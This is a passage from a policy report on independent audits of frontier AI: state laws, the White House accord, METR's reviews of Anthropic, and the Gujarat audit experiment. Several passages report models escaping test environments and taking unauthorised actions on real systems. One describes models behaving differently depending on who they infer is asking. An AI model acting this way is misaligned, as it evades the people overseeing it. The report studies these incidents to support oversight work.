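AB 1405 requires California's Government Operations Agency to set up an online registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or carry out a "covered" audit without registering. SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that assesses the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs in order to comply with state law.

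CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) describes what registration involves. Auditors pay an annual fee, give the agency information to publish, and show their registration number in advertisements. They must give each audited company a report with a signed statement that the audit followed the law. Anyone can report misconduct through the registry, and the agency can investigate, remove an auditor from the registry, and refer the case to the Attorney General. Licensed accountants who meet certain conditions are exempt from some of these rules because they already answer to the state's Board of Accountancy.

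A registered auditor must turn down an audit if it has a financial, business or employment interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity. It also can't seek or negotiate for employment with the company it is auditing. An earlier draft would have banned auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit, and Brundage and colleagues want waiting periods like this from AAL-2 upwards. Under the enacted version, an auditor could apply for a job with the company within days of signing the report, unless the general rule about interests prevented it.

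Registration shows that an auditor has identified itself and accepted some rules. It doesn't show that the auditor can recognise a dangerous model.

SB 813 requires the same agency to publish, by 1 January 2028, criteria and application requirements for "independent verification organizations" (IVOs), which are auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risk. The process is much like accreditation. According to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an IVO may accept market-rate fees from the company it assesses, but the fee must not depend on the result, and the company must not control the IVO's conclusions. The agency must also write procedures for suspending an IVO and consider problems such as conflicts of interest, misleading audit reports and lapses in cybersecurity.

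The agency must also convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies to help identify standards. The engineers know the systems well, but they will be advising on rules for the people who may later judge their employers. Rivalry between the companies should help a little, since each has a reason to object to a rule that suits only a competitor, but it won't help if they would all prefer a lenient rule.

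SB 813 does not specify how an IVO should judge an AI system. Each applicant proposes its own benchmarks, metrics and methods, so two IVOs could measure the same risk differently and reach different conclusions. According to an analysis for a California Assembly committee, an earlier draft would have created a state commission to publish two sets of standards for AI systems, one for compliance with the law and a higher one for best practice. The enacted law has no such commission.

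Neither law requires developers to buy an audit, and SB 813 expressly lets them operate in California without one. SB 813 still gives them a modest incentive to get one, because a court hearing a lawsuit over harm caused by an AI system can treat an audit that followed a recognised standard as relevant, but not conclusive, evidence.

The California Chamber of Commerce opposed AB 1405 as drafted. Its representative told legislators that the bill was "premature" because there were no objective standards for judging auditors, and that a registry without such standards would "breed distrust", according to Citizen Portal. The head of the Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for AI legislation, argued at the same hearing that registered auditors could give the public the kind of confidence that audited accounts give investors.

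The Chamber represents businesses that might one day have to pay for audits, but its objection is fair, because a customer could easily mistake a registration number for proof of quality. The criteria for IVOs are due a year before the registry, which partly addresses the objection, but an auditor can register without becoming an IVO.

### Virginia's study, and the dates together

Virginia is at an earlier stage. HB 797 directs the state's Joint Commission on Technology and Science to study the licensing of independent AI auditors and recommend legislation, but it doesn't create a licence or require an audit. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* says legislators are likely to consider a licensing bill in early 2027 if the study goes as intended. The group worked on the Illinois and California laws and may be too optimistic about the timing.

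| Law | Duties on developers | Auditors and standards |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework: already in force | No outside audit required |
| Illinois SB 315 | Most duties: 1 January 2027. Annual audit: 1 January 2028 | Each developer finds its own qualified auditor |
| California SB 813 | None | Criteria for IVOs: by 1 January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | None | Registry: by 1 January 2029. Unregistered auditors barred from the same date |
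| Virginia HB 797 | None | Study of licensing; a bill is possible in early 2027 |

Illinois's audit duty begins on the day California's criteria are due. California's agency will then have to consider applications, so unless it finishes early, the first Illinois audits could start before any IVO exists. Illinois developers need a qualified auditor, though not one approved by California, and published criteria would have helped them and the Attorney General decide who qualifies.

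### What the Carnegie report wants from California

The Carnegie report calls SB 53 a critical first step and recommends that California strengthen the organisations and methods available for evaluating AI and make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. It also recommends that the state prepare for the possibility that AI will fully automate AI research, which could make models improve much faster than regulators expect.

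The report also identifies decisions California still has to make in carrying out SB 53, such as which companies the law should cover and how detailed their frameworks should be. If California accepts vague frameworks and companies publish much the same document in Illinois, auditors there will have little to check.

Some contributors have ties to the organisations under discussion. One works at Transluce, which is an assessor at OpenAI and would benefit from more demand for evaluation. Others have since moved to Anthropic, and one adviser has moved to OpenAI. But California probably couldn't get detailed advice on this subject only from people without such ties.

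### The White House accord

President Trump and executives from Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia and xAI (which the White House now lists under SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI.

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control in the two-page accord. Each company should monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and make sure they don't hack into systems or gain access to them in unintended ways. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had recently disclosed incidents in which models got beyond their test environments. An internal team and an independent external auditor or evaluator should each check that these controls work. Finally, an independent committee of the board should receive reports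 from all of them and make sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord's structure resembles the Institute of Internal Auditors' three layers, with an outside party added. The accord creates no legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

The accord set no dates, but the companies agreed on some on 3 December at a meeting with the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls, according to Stan. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also "aim" to have a board committee meet by then to review its compliance.

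The auditor's job changed slightly between the two documents. In September, it was to assess whether a company's controls were working. In the December statement, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, it is "to monitor model safety". A company could hire a firm to do either and say that it had kept its promise, but the work is different. A firm assessing controls might test whether an alarm goes off when a model tries to enter a system it shouldn't, while a firm monitoring model safety would have to keep watching the model itself.

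The term "auditor" is loose as well, since the accord also accepts an "evaluator". OpenAI has already presented its embedded assessments as meeting its commitments under the accord, although each covers only part of the company's work. Stan points out that auditors have no deadline for finishing.

### Hiring the auditor before writing the standards

An auditor's criteria should be set before the work starts, but the companies that signed the accord have until a month after the hiring deadline to write their minimum standards.

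Suppose a company hires a firm on 20 December to audit the controls on its coding agents. They agree on a fee, a team and a schedule, but the company hasn't decided what counts as adequate control. On 31 January it adopts a standard under which software flags unusual network activity and an employee looks at the flags. The auditor can confirm that this happens. If the standard had required the software to catch 95% of break-in attempts within ten minutes, the auditor would have had to stage some attempts, which would have taken more time and different skills.

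The company in this example chose its auditor before deciding how demanding the audit would be. An auditor who thinks the standard is too weak can object or resign, but doing so risks an existing contract. If the company had set the standard first, the auditor could have turned the job down or quoted a price that reflected the work.

Some companies may ask their auditors to help write the standards. This might well produce better standards than the companies would write alone, but the auditors would later be judging their own work.

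The standards are also internal, so each of the six companies could write different ones. A favourable audit at Google would then show little about how Google compares with Meta. The signatories did agree to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, which could eventually give their auditors common criteria.

Hiring early has advantages. An auditor who starts in December can learn how the company works, point out vague passages while the standards are still in draft, and record how well the controls worked beforehand. If the contract also lets the auditor apply outside criteria, as Brundage and colleagues recommend, a weak internal standard would do less damage.

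The board committees' first meetings are due by the same day as the standards, when an auditor hired on 31 December will have been at work for a month. Even an AAL-1 audit can take several months, so at those meetings the committees will probably learn that the company has formed a team, hired an auditor and written some standards, but not whether the controls work.

### Who counts as independent

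Avani Desai, chief executive of the assessment firm Schellman, criticized the accord more generally in November, before the companies had set any dates. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord calls for independent assessments without defining who may carry them out, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality.

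Desai gives the example of an evaluator that accepts a narrow scope, runs its tests and issues a favourable report. If it also helped design the controls, it has a reason to find them satisfactory. If the scope left out the main risks, customers might still take the report as an endorsement of the whole system. Desai thinks independence matters most when an assessor finds a problem the developer would rather not hear about, because the board committee can't deal with it if someone has persuaded the assessor to play it down.

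Desai wants assessors to disclose commercial relationships before they start, use defined criteria, explain their methods and submit to independent quality reviews. Accreditation would help in some cases. Reports should state what the assessor left out.

Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, so it would benefit if the accord's companies had to use accredited firms. A small non-profit that knows a lot about frontier models might struggle to meet rules designed around the assurance profession. Desai partly allows for this by arguing that AI audits need both technical evaluators and assurance professionals, and that neither group is automatically qualified to do the whole audit.

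The gap is real, even though Schellman has an interest in filling it. California's Chamber of Commerce, which has roughly the opposite interest, made a similar complaint about AB 1405. SB 813 shows that lawmakers can write basic rules on independence in a few lines, such as the ban on fees that depend on the result. The signatories could put the same ban in their contracts this month.

### The case for a voluntary scheme

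Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the administration's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The administration has resisted calls for new AI safety rules and prefers companies to take responsibility for their own systems. At the White House, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg stressed that the public needs to be confident the technology works as intended, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Companies that want people to trust their products have a commercial reason to let outsiders check them.

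A voluntary scheme can also start sooner. The six companies are due to have auditors about three months after signing the accord, while Illinois allowed almost 18 months between the governor's signature and the start of its audit duty.

The accord is also easier to change than a state law. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says that evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want are still hard to build, and that there is little agreement about the main risks. The Carnegie report warns that governments that act too early may entrench policies that don't work. A test named in a law could soon be out of date, as happened with Anthropic's own tests of automated research. The accord also applies the same commitments everywhere, while companies can reasonably complain about what Levi and colleagues call an emerging patchwork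 of state laws.

These are good reasons to keep the criteria flexible, but not to make the audit optional. Illinois has made the audit compulsory and left much of the content to frameworks that developers update every year. Legislators elsewhere could do the same without choosing a test.

A voluntary scheme is weakest when a company no longer wants to take part. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that when the task force started work in October, it told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". But the accord has no clear penalty for missing a deadline, according to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026). The signatories accepted that turning their commitments into law might eventually make sense.

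The public may also learn very little from these audits. Mascellino writes that auditors under the accord report to a committee of the company's board, and mentions no duty to publish. A signatory could apparently receive a report of serious problems, fix them and never disclose the findings. From 2028, developers covered by the Illinois law will at least have to publish a redacted report on whether they followed their own safety frameworks.

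## How independence and criteria differed across the cases

A company can give up control over one part of a review and keep control over the rest. METR took no fee from Anthropic, for instance, but Anthropic decided what METR could see. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) therefore treats independence as a property of the whole arrangement, not just of the evaluator.

### Who controlled the reviewers

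The European and American cases take up two rows each because their rules create two different kinds of review.

| Review | Who chose the reviewer | Who paid | Who controlled access | Who could edit or stop publication | Who could end the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR on Anthropic's risk reports | Anthropic and METR, by agreement | METR's donors | Anthropic | Anthropic: a veto over three of the five reviews, and redaction only by November 2026 | Anthropic, by not asking for another review |
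| Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI | The AI company | METR and Transluce take no fee; Anthropic pays Accenture | The AI company | The AI company can redact; Transluce can't publish results on OpenAI's internal models | The AI company, by withdrawing its invitation |
| Michigan sepsis study | The researchers themselves | The university employed them | The hospital, which held the records | The researchers and the journal; Epic could only reply | The researchers or their university |
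| New York bias audits | The employer or software company | The employer or software company | The employer or software company | The employer, by not posting the summary | The client, by hiring another firm next year |
| EU Code of Practice | The developer | Usually the developer | The developer, within the Code's terms | The Code gives evaluators no right to publish | The developer |
| EU notified bodies | Usually the maker | The maker | The body can demand data and further tests | The body issues a certificate, not a public review | The maker can use another body for its next product |
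| Illinois audits, from 2028 | The developer | The developer | The developer, subject to the Act | The developer can redact the report but must publish it | The developer, but it still needs an audit every year |
| White House accord | The AI company | The AI company | The AI company | The auditor reports to a board committee, with no duty to publish | The AI company |

Only the Michigan researchers could do their review without the developer's agreement, because their hospital already had the model's scores and its patients' records. By contrast, nobody outside a frontier developer has its training records or the logs of its internal models.

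Refusing fees makes an evaluator more financially independent, but doesn't help with the other columns of the table. METR is funded by donations, apart from a small contract with the EU's AI Office, and can't accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies. But it still needs companies to give it access. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) argue in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that the developer controls the terms whether it pays the evaluator or only invites one. They work for evaluation organisations that might gain from different rules, but the embedded assessments at OpenAI support their point.

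Other industries have found ways to stop a company from dismissing its reviewer. Kalkar and colleagues describe how Britain's financial regulator can order an outside review of a firm and make the firm pay for it. Meta set up a trust, initially with $130 million, to fund the board that hears appeals against its decisions on users' posts. Trustees must agree before anyone ends a board member's contract, so Meta can't easily remove a member over one decision. But Meta still has to add money to the trust, so it could let the board run out of funds.

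A contract can also specify what happens to an evaluator's notes. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) mentions escrow, in which a third party holds sensitive material, and warns that too much company control over notes could undermine an assessment. If a company ended a review early and kept the notes, the evaluator might struggle to show what the review had found.

### What internal audit does better

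An internal audit team would fail most of the tests in the table, since the company employs it and can keep its reports private. It can still find things an outsider would miss. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) compare ways of setting up such a team. They argue from auditing standards and practice in other industries, and don't measure how well internal audit works at AI companies.

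The main advantage of internal auditors is that they stay after a review ends, so they can check whether a fix is still in place six months later. They know which teams bypass the written procedure. They also work on the company's own secure systems, so the company can show them sensitive material without sending it elsewhere.

Internal auditors can also start quickly because nobody has to negotiate a contract first, but their reviews aren't necessarily quick. Gomez and colleagues say that a rapid review, which gives only limited assurance, takes six to eight weeks, whereas METR, an external reviewer, sent Anthropic a draft review of the Opus 4.6 report after two weeks.

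Checking more often brings the bigger gain in speed. Gomez and colleagues put the gap between major model releases at about 110 days, so a developer might release three models between annual audits. They suggest different schedules for different subjects. Findings about a model's behaviour go out of date fastest, because people keep discovering new ways round its safeguards. Access controls and monitoring change more slowly, and the rules on who approves a release change slowest. An annual audit may be enough for those rules, while software could check some technical controls almost continuously.

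In the medical chatbot example, the doctor stopped reading conversations in March. An internal team that checked the reading records every month would notice by April, whereas an outside auditor who came once a year might not find out until the following January. But patients would be more likely to hear about it from the outside auditor.

Gomez and colleagues accept that outsiders may see internal audit as "marking one's own homework". Staffing adds to the problem because the people who understand a frontier model best often helped to build its safeguards, and they shouldn't audit their own work. A waiting period before they join the audit team would help, but it would also shrink an already small pool of candidates.

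They prefer to have a chief audit executive inside the company bring in outside specialists, and they cite METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report as an example of this kind of joint work. METR's review is a poor example because METR used its own method and published its own conclusions, whereas in a joint audit the internal team owns the plan and the method. A specialist who only contributes to an internal report can improve it, but can't give the public an independent opinion.

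### The Gujarat experiment

The best experimental evidence on whether firms distort audit findings by choosing and paying their own auditors comes from pollution control in India. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment run with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, a heavily industrial state.

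Since 1996, the state had required its more polluting plants to submit an audit every year. The plants in the study hired and paid private firms to do these audits. Under the rules, auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for filing false reports. Even so, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the system produced unreliable information. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000. Many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

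The experiment covered 473 plants. The researchers chose about half of them at random for a new system with four parts:

- **Appointment:** The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- **Pay:** Auditors received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- **Back-checks:** Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, typically within two weeks.
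- **Accuracy bonus:** In the second year, the fee ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks.

The researchers also back-checked some plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a harmful air pollutant, but the researchers found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' particulate readings fell just below the limit, compared with 19% of the back-checks. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant complied.

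The new system cut these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from attracting better auditors. Some false reporting continued under the new system, where 39% of auditors' particulate readings were just below the limit, compared with 14% of back-checks.

Plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.) The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for them. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could easily have been chance. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system also influenced the average. When the researchers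 capped the most extreme readings, the reduction shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, although they had reasons to think those readings were genuine.

Duflo and colleagues tested the four parts as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Auditors reported noticeably higher pollution as soon as the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus had an effect of its own. But the researchers introduced the bonus for every plant in the new system at the same time, so this evidence is weaker than the main result.

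### How far the result applies to AI

Gujarat already had certified auditors, compulsory rotation and penalties for false reports, but its audits were still unreliable. This suggests that qualifications alone may not make audits reliable under California's registry or Europe's notified bodies. The evidence comes from one experiment in one state, and Duflo and colleagues caution that the result may not hold in other industries.

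Commercial firms carry out New York City's hiring audits, and they compete for clients who choose and pay them. The main result is a calculation that a second firm could repeat with the same data. The city could assign auditors at random, pay them from a fund employers contribute to, and have someone recalculate one audit in five. It would also need to know which employers the law covers, and the current law makes that very hard.

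Frontier models are harder to back-check because two honest testers can get different results. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* points out that the same input can produce different outputs depending on the model's version, its settings or chance. Fathom promotes independent verification organisations, so it has no obvious reason to exaggerate the difficulty. Suppose a filter blocks 95% of attacks, and two testers each try 100. About one time in 20, their results will differ by six percentage points or more by chance. If they each try 10,000, their results will rarely differ by more than 0.6 points, provided they use the same kinds of attack on the same version of the model.

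Repeating a check won't settle a disagreement about method. METR's estimates of the speed-up at Anthropic varied widely depending on how it analysed the same benchmark scores, and a second reviewer could in good faith have preferred a different analysis. Back-checks in AI would therefore work best on questions with a definite answer, such as whether a log is complete or whether a saved version of a model gets the reported score. An accuracy bonus would be risky for less definite questions, because it might reward reviewers for agreeing with each other.

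AI also has fewer reviewers to choose from than Gujarat, where 42 audit firms were at work in the first year and more of them wanted to join the new system than it could use. Kalkar and colleagues say the pool of qualified AI evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with the companies' own staff and contractors. They quote CDT's warning about an ideological "monoculture" of people with similar social circles and views of AI risk. Random assignment can stop a company from choosing a lenient reviewer, but it does little about assumptions that all the reviewers share. Evaluators also specialise, so a team that is good at testing cyberattacks may know little about biological weapons.

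The reduction in pollution depended on a regulator that acted on bad reports. In the year before the experiment, Gujarat's regulator had cut off water or electricity to about 10% of the plants in the study. The White House accord has no comparable penalty, so more honest audits under it might not change what companies do.

AI companies could still adopt the central pool. Kalkar and colleagues propose a compulsory fund, paid for by AI companies, whose administrator would choose and pay the evaluator. Part of the money would be reserved for repeating evaluations, and neither the companies nor the original evaluator could block its use. They compare the present system to the credit ratings market before the 2008 financial crisis, when a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another.

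Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests a voluntary version that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, would help start. This would be quicker to set up, and an evaluator's fee would not depend on its verdict on any one company. But companies that dislike the verdicts could stop contributing. The Forum describes third-party assessment as something its members carry out "where appropriate", which leaves them a lot of discretion.

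### Who set the criteria, and could anyone fail?

The auditors in Gujarat could check against a clear limit of 150 milligrams of particulates per cubic metre of gas. In most of the AI cases, the reviewer had either no such limit or one the company had written for itself.

Checking a company's own claim can be a real test if the claim is specific enough. METR found Anthropic's case on automated research inadequate, Apollo's four claims about OpenAI's models could be disproved, and an Illinois auditor will be able to find that a developer broke its safety framework. But in all three cases, a company can make failure less likely next time by claiming less.

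The Michigan researchers used their own definition of sepsis, so Epic didn't choose the measure of success. The model was less accurate than Epic had reported, but there was no agreed minimum accuracy it had to meet.

New York's hiring law sets no pass mark. If the city adopted every part of the Gujarat system, the published ratios would be more trustworthy, but an employer with a very low ratio would still be in compliance. METR's May review was not fully independent, because Anthropic could have vetoed it, but METR had a definite claim to test.

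A developer that signs the EU's Code can fail to comply by skipping an outside evaluation without a valid exception, but it decides for itself how much risk is acceptable. The EU's standards for high-risk systems and the companies' internal standards under the White House accord are unfinished, so nobody can yet say how hard they will be to fail.

Connecticut has taken a different approach from the other American states. According to Kalkar and colleagues, a law passed in May 2026 sets up a pilot in which up to five approved organisations will assess AI systems against standards set by the state, not by the companies being assessed. Companies that pass can use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases. Assessment is voluntary, so a company that expects to fail can stay out.

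A government standard can also be too easy to meet. Kalkar and colleagues cite a draft bill from Anthropic under which the government would act only if an evaluation found an "imminent catastrophic risk", defined as one that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. Such a high threshold makes sense for emergency powers such as blocking a release, but it would miss nearly all the harm in the hiring and hospital cases if it were the main test of whether a model is acceptable.

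Kalkar and colleagues would also let reviewers report that they lack enough evidence to reach a conclusion, so that a company can't do better by withholding records than by handing over bad ones. They would separate criteria that reviewers can already measure reliably from those that still need a method.

### What ISO/IEC 42001 and AEF-1 settle

Companies and evaluators can already use two standards that are narrower in scope. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal checks that an organisation uses to manage its AI. A certificate means the certifier has judged that the organisation has such a system for the part of its business named on the certificate. A company can fail if, for instance, it has no proper process for assessing risks. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements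 for the bodies that issue the certificates.

ISO/IEC 42001 leaves the organisation to decide how much risk it will accept, and a certificate is not a test result for any particular model. An organisation with good procedures can also manage risk badly in practice. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, an American credit-reporting company. It had documented its risks and incident-handling procedures, but in 2017 attackers breached it through a known weakness it had not fixed.

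AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, covers the evaluation rather than the company. It sets minimum conditions for the evaluator's independence, access and openness about methods. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that risk-management standards generally call for independent review but give little guidance on how to secure it, a gap that AEF-1 fills. If developers accepted AEF-1, evaluators wouldn't have to negotiate basic terms from scratch each time, and readers could compare those terms more easily. But the standard is voluntary, and an evaluator who insists on it may not get the work.

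AEF-1 also doesn't establish whether a test measures the right thing or what result would be unacceptable. Suppose the medical chatbot company has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and hires an evaluator on AEF-1 terms, and the evaluator finds that the chatbot misses 4 out of 100 heart attacks. Readers would have good reason to trust that figure, but neither standard sets a limit on how many misses are acceptable.

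## Why third-party reviews are so often pending

Reviews are late partly because of contract terms, which AEF-1 could help to standardise. They are also late because reviewers are scarce, companies guard their secrets, and a developer can usually release its model whether or not the review is finished. Readers can't tell from the word "pending" which of these reasons applies, or even whether a reviewer has started work.

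### Five meanings of "pending"

| Situation | Example | What to ask |
|---|---|---|
| No reviewer appointed | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could request a review of the August 2026 risk report but, as thezvi noted, had not | Who can appoint a reviewer, and has anyone done so? |
| Reviewer named, but terms or access unsettled | In summer 2026, Anthropic said it was planning a METR review of incidents during testing | Has the reviewer signed a contract and received access? |
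| Under way | Apollo's four-month assessment at OpenAI | When did the work begin, and when is the report due? |
| Finished, awaiting redaction | METR's Opus 4.6 review from 4 to 12 March 2026 | When did the company get the draft, and can it block publication? |
| Finished, but on a model since replaced | METR's November 2026 review, which covered Anthropic's models as of 15 July | Which models did the reviewer examine? |

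In the last case the company has a published review to point to, but the model its customers now use may have none.

One report can be in several of these situations at once. By early November 2026, METR had reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August report but had not published a review of the material on biological and chemical weapons.

The status of a promised review can be hard to determine. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* described incidents in which Claude models took unauthorised actions on real computer systems during tests. The company said it was planning to work with METR on an independent review and would share more "in the coming weeks". METR's *Updates* page, whose latest entry is from 5 November, doesn't list such a review. But the page also leaves out some of METR's largest reports, so the omission doesn't show that the review was late or cancelled.

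Asking the reviewer how far a review has got may not help, because the information belongs to the company and usually only the company can make it public. Under the confidentiality policy that METR described in February 2026, only the researchers working on an unreleased model are allowed to know which company made it or when the evaluation will take place, and they refer to the model by an animal codename. METR also warns its staff that confirming they *don't* have access to something can reveal information.

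Some reviews that seem to be pending will never appear. In early 2026, METR examined the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a company could withdraw without public notice until it had approved some of its non-public information for the report. These four stayed, but the public could not know whether a fifth had withdrawn.

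### How long METR's reviews of Anthropic took

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are unusually easy to time, because METR published the dates of most stages.

| Report reviewed | Date of report | Review published | Days between | Anthropic's models by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot sabotage report | 28 October 2025 (draft sent to METR on 20 August) | 28 October 2025 | 0 (69 from the draft) | Sonnet 4.5 had been out since September |
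| Opus 4.6 sabotage report | 11 February 2026 (sent to METR) | 12 March 2026 | 29 | The public had been using Opus 4.6 for weeks |
| February report, automated R&D | 24 February 2026 | 8 May 2026 | 73 | Selected partners had Mythos Preview |
| August report, misalignment | 14 August 2026 | 20 October 2026 | 67 | Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 were out |
| August report, automated R&D | 14 August 2026 | 5 November 2026 | 83 | Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 were out |

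Anthropic released the pilot report and METR's review together, so no reader had to rely on the report alone. But the release came 69 days after the first draft, and until then the public had neither document.

A report's date also makes its review look more current than it is. The August report covered the period up to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. METR's review of the section on automated R&D came out 113 days after that date. A developer's major releases are usually about that far apart, so a review at this pace would come out around the same time as the next major model.

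The gap is sometimes much shorter. METR published its pre-release evaluations of Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 three weeks apart. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 2025 evaluations of OpenAI's GPT-4.5, o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, at intervals of 48, 113 and 104 days.

Reviewing took most of the time. For the Opus 4.6 report, METR took 14 days to send Anthropic a draft. Anthropic then took six days to revise its report, METR updated its review in a day, and Anthropic's check before publication took the last eight days. METR started on the February report ten days after its release, worked on it for 52 days and published 11 days later.

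A review of an older model can still be useful. Anthropic wrote its first two sabotage reports to also cover future models within a stated scope, and METR agreed or mostly agreed that the risk from those models would also be low. In its Opus 4.6 review, METR wanted to add the condition that no other major AI developer was using a Claude model at scale, perhaps with weaker safeguards. If a report states its conditions precisely, readers can check whether a new model meets them. An old review also stays relevant if people keep using the old product, as many hospitals did with the first version of Epic's sepsis model.

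### Too few reviewers

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs experts to match every role on the development team. He argues that auditors can't check the work of a role that none of them shares. By this standard, METR's two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic fell far short of a full audit team.

The same few organisations also do most of the work. Between late August and early November 2026, METR published its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, evaluations of two new Claude models, a test of OpenAI's monitoring systems, its study of Anthropic's research speed and two reviews of Anthropic's August report. Its president also gave written testimony to the US Senate. In the spring, METR was reviewing the February report while finishing the Opus 4.6 review and examining four companies' internal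 agents. This workload is a likely reason that the February review took 52 days, though METR doesn't give it as one.

Money was probably not METR's main constraint by then, since its donors had committed $71 million. Hiring reviewers takes longer than raising money, especially if recruits from AI companies have to wait before they can review a former employer.

### Security

Reviewers need access to some of the technology industry's most valuable secrets. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) describes a stalemate in which developers restrict access because the security risks are poorly understood, leaving evaluators without the information they need. The paper, published by the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, draws on discussions with 39 experts from AI companies, evaluators and elsewhere. Google,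 which has an interest in how much outsiders can see, supported the project.

Hurel and colleagues sort the risks into seven categories:

- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its capabilities
- tampering with it
- bypassing its safeguards
- accidental exposure of data
- stolen login details
- access that continues after it should have ended.

Each risk is rated for six types of access, from sending prompts to handling a model's internals or training data. A shared scale like this could save time because a company could demand fewer precautions from someone who only sends prompts than from someone who handles the weights.

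A security breach at METR shows why companies worry. METR (2026) reported that in March one of its researchers was running AI agents on a personal cloud server when a flaw in an AI-written app disabled the login check. An attacker found the server, asked one of the agents for its key to a company's public models, and used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. METR was slow to notice, partly because its evaluations normally use so much computing and partly because it got the credits free.

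In May, METR learned that attackers were probing its systems, possibly to get access to frontier models. An outside researcher also found a bug that exposed unpublished evaluation data. Some of that data came from sensitive models and shouldn't have been in the database. METR found no sign that the attackers had discovered the bug. While it investigated the attack, it shut down nearly all its public services and cut off its own staff's access to sensitive data. An evaluator can't do much confidential work under those conditions, although METR doesn't say whether this delayed any reviews. It has since hired a security lead.

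Routine precautions can also delay reviews. Only the METR researchers assigned to an unreleased model can see its outputs, so METR can't easily add another researcher to a review that is running late.

Developers have to consider harm to outsiders as well as leaks. In three of the incidents Anthropic described, a misconfiguration in a third party's test environment let Claude models reach the internet while they were running without cyber safeguards for the tests. Such incidents give a company good reason to inspect an evaluator's systems before sharing a model, which adds a step before the review can begin.

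### Contracts, methods and short testing windows

METR began to receive employee-like access at Anthropic 33 days after Amodei and Altman promised it to outsiders, and OpenAI took 65 days to announce its first agreements. The companies presumably spent some of that time choosing assessors, but they also had to agree with them on matters such as payment, redactions and disputes.

Reviewers also have to work out their methods as they go. METR said the process for its spring exercise with four companies had "no established template and many moving parts". Delayed AI standards have caused a similar problem in the European Union.

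Even a simple test can be hard to design. Krywko reports on an August 2026 Transluce study that found frontier models behave differently depending on who they infer is asking. The effects were small on average, but models were more cautious with people they took for employees of AI companies. Older models sometimes mentioned in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones did not. A careful tester might therefore have to repeat a test under several identities, and there is no agreed rule for how many are enough.

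When reviewers get only a short time with a model before release, they leave some of their work until afterwards. When METR (2026) assessed how well Claude Mythos 5.1 could do AI research, it had ten business days to test the model, half the period that the EU's Code of Practice gives as an example. METR ran a small number of tests and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. Anthropic could also review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text.

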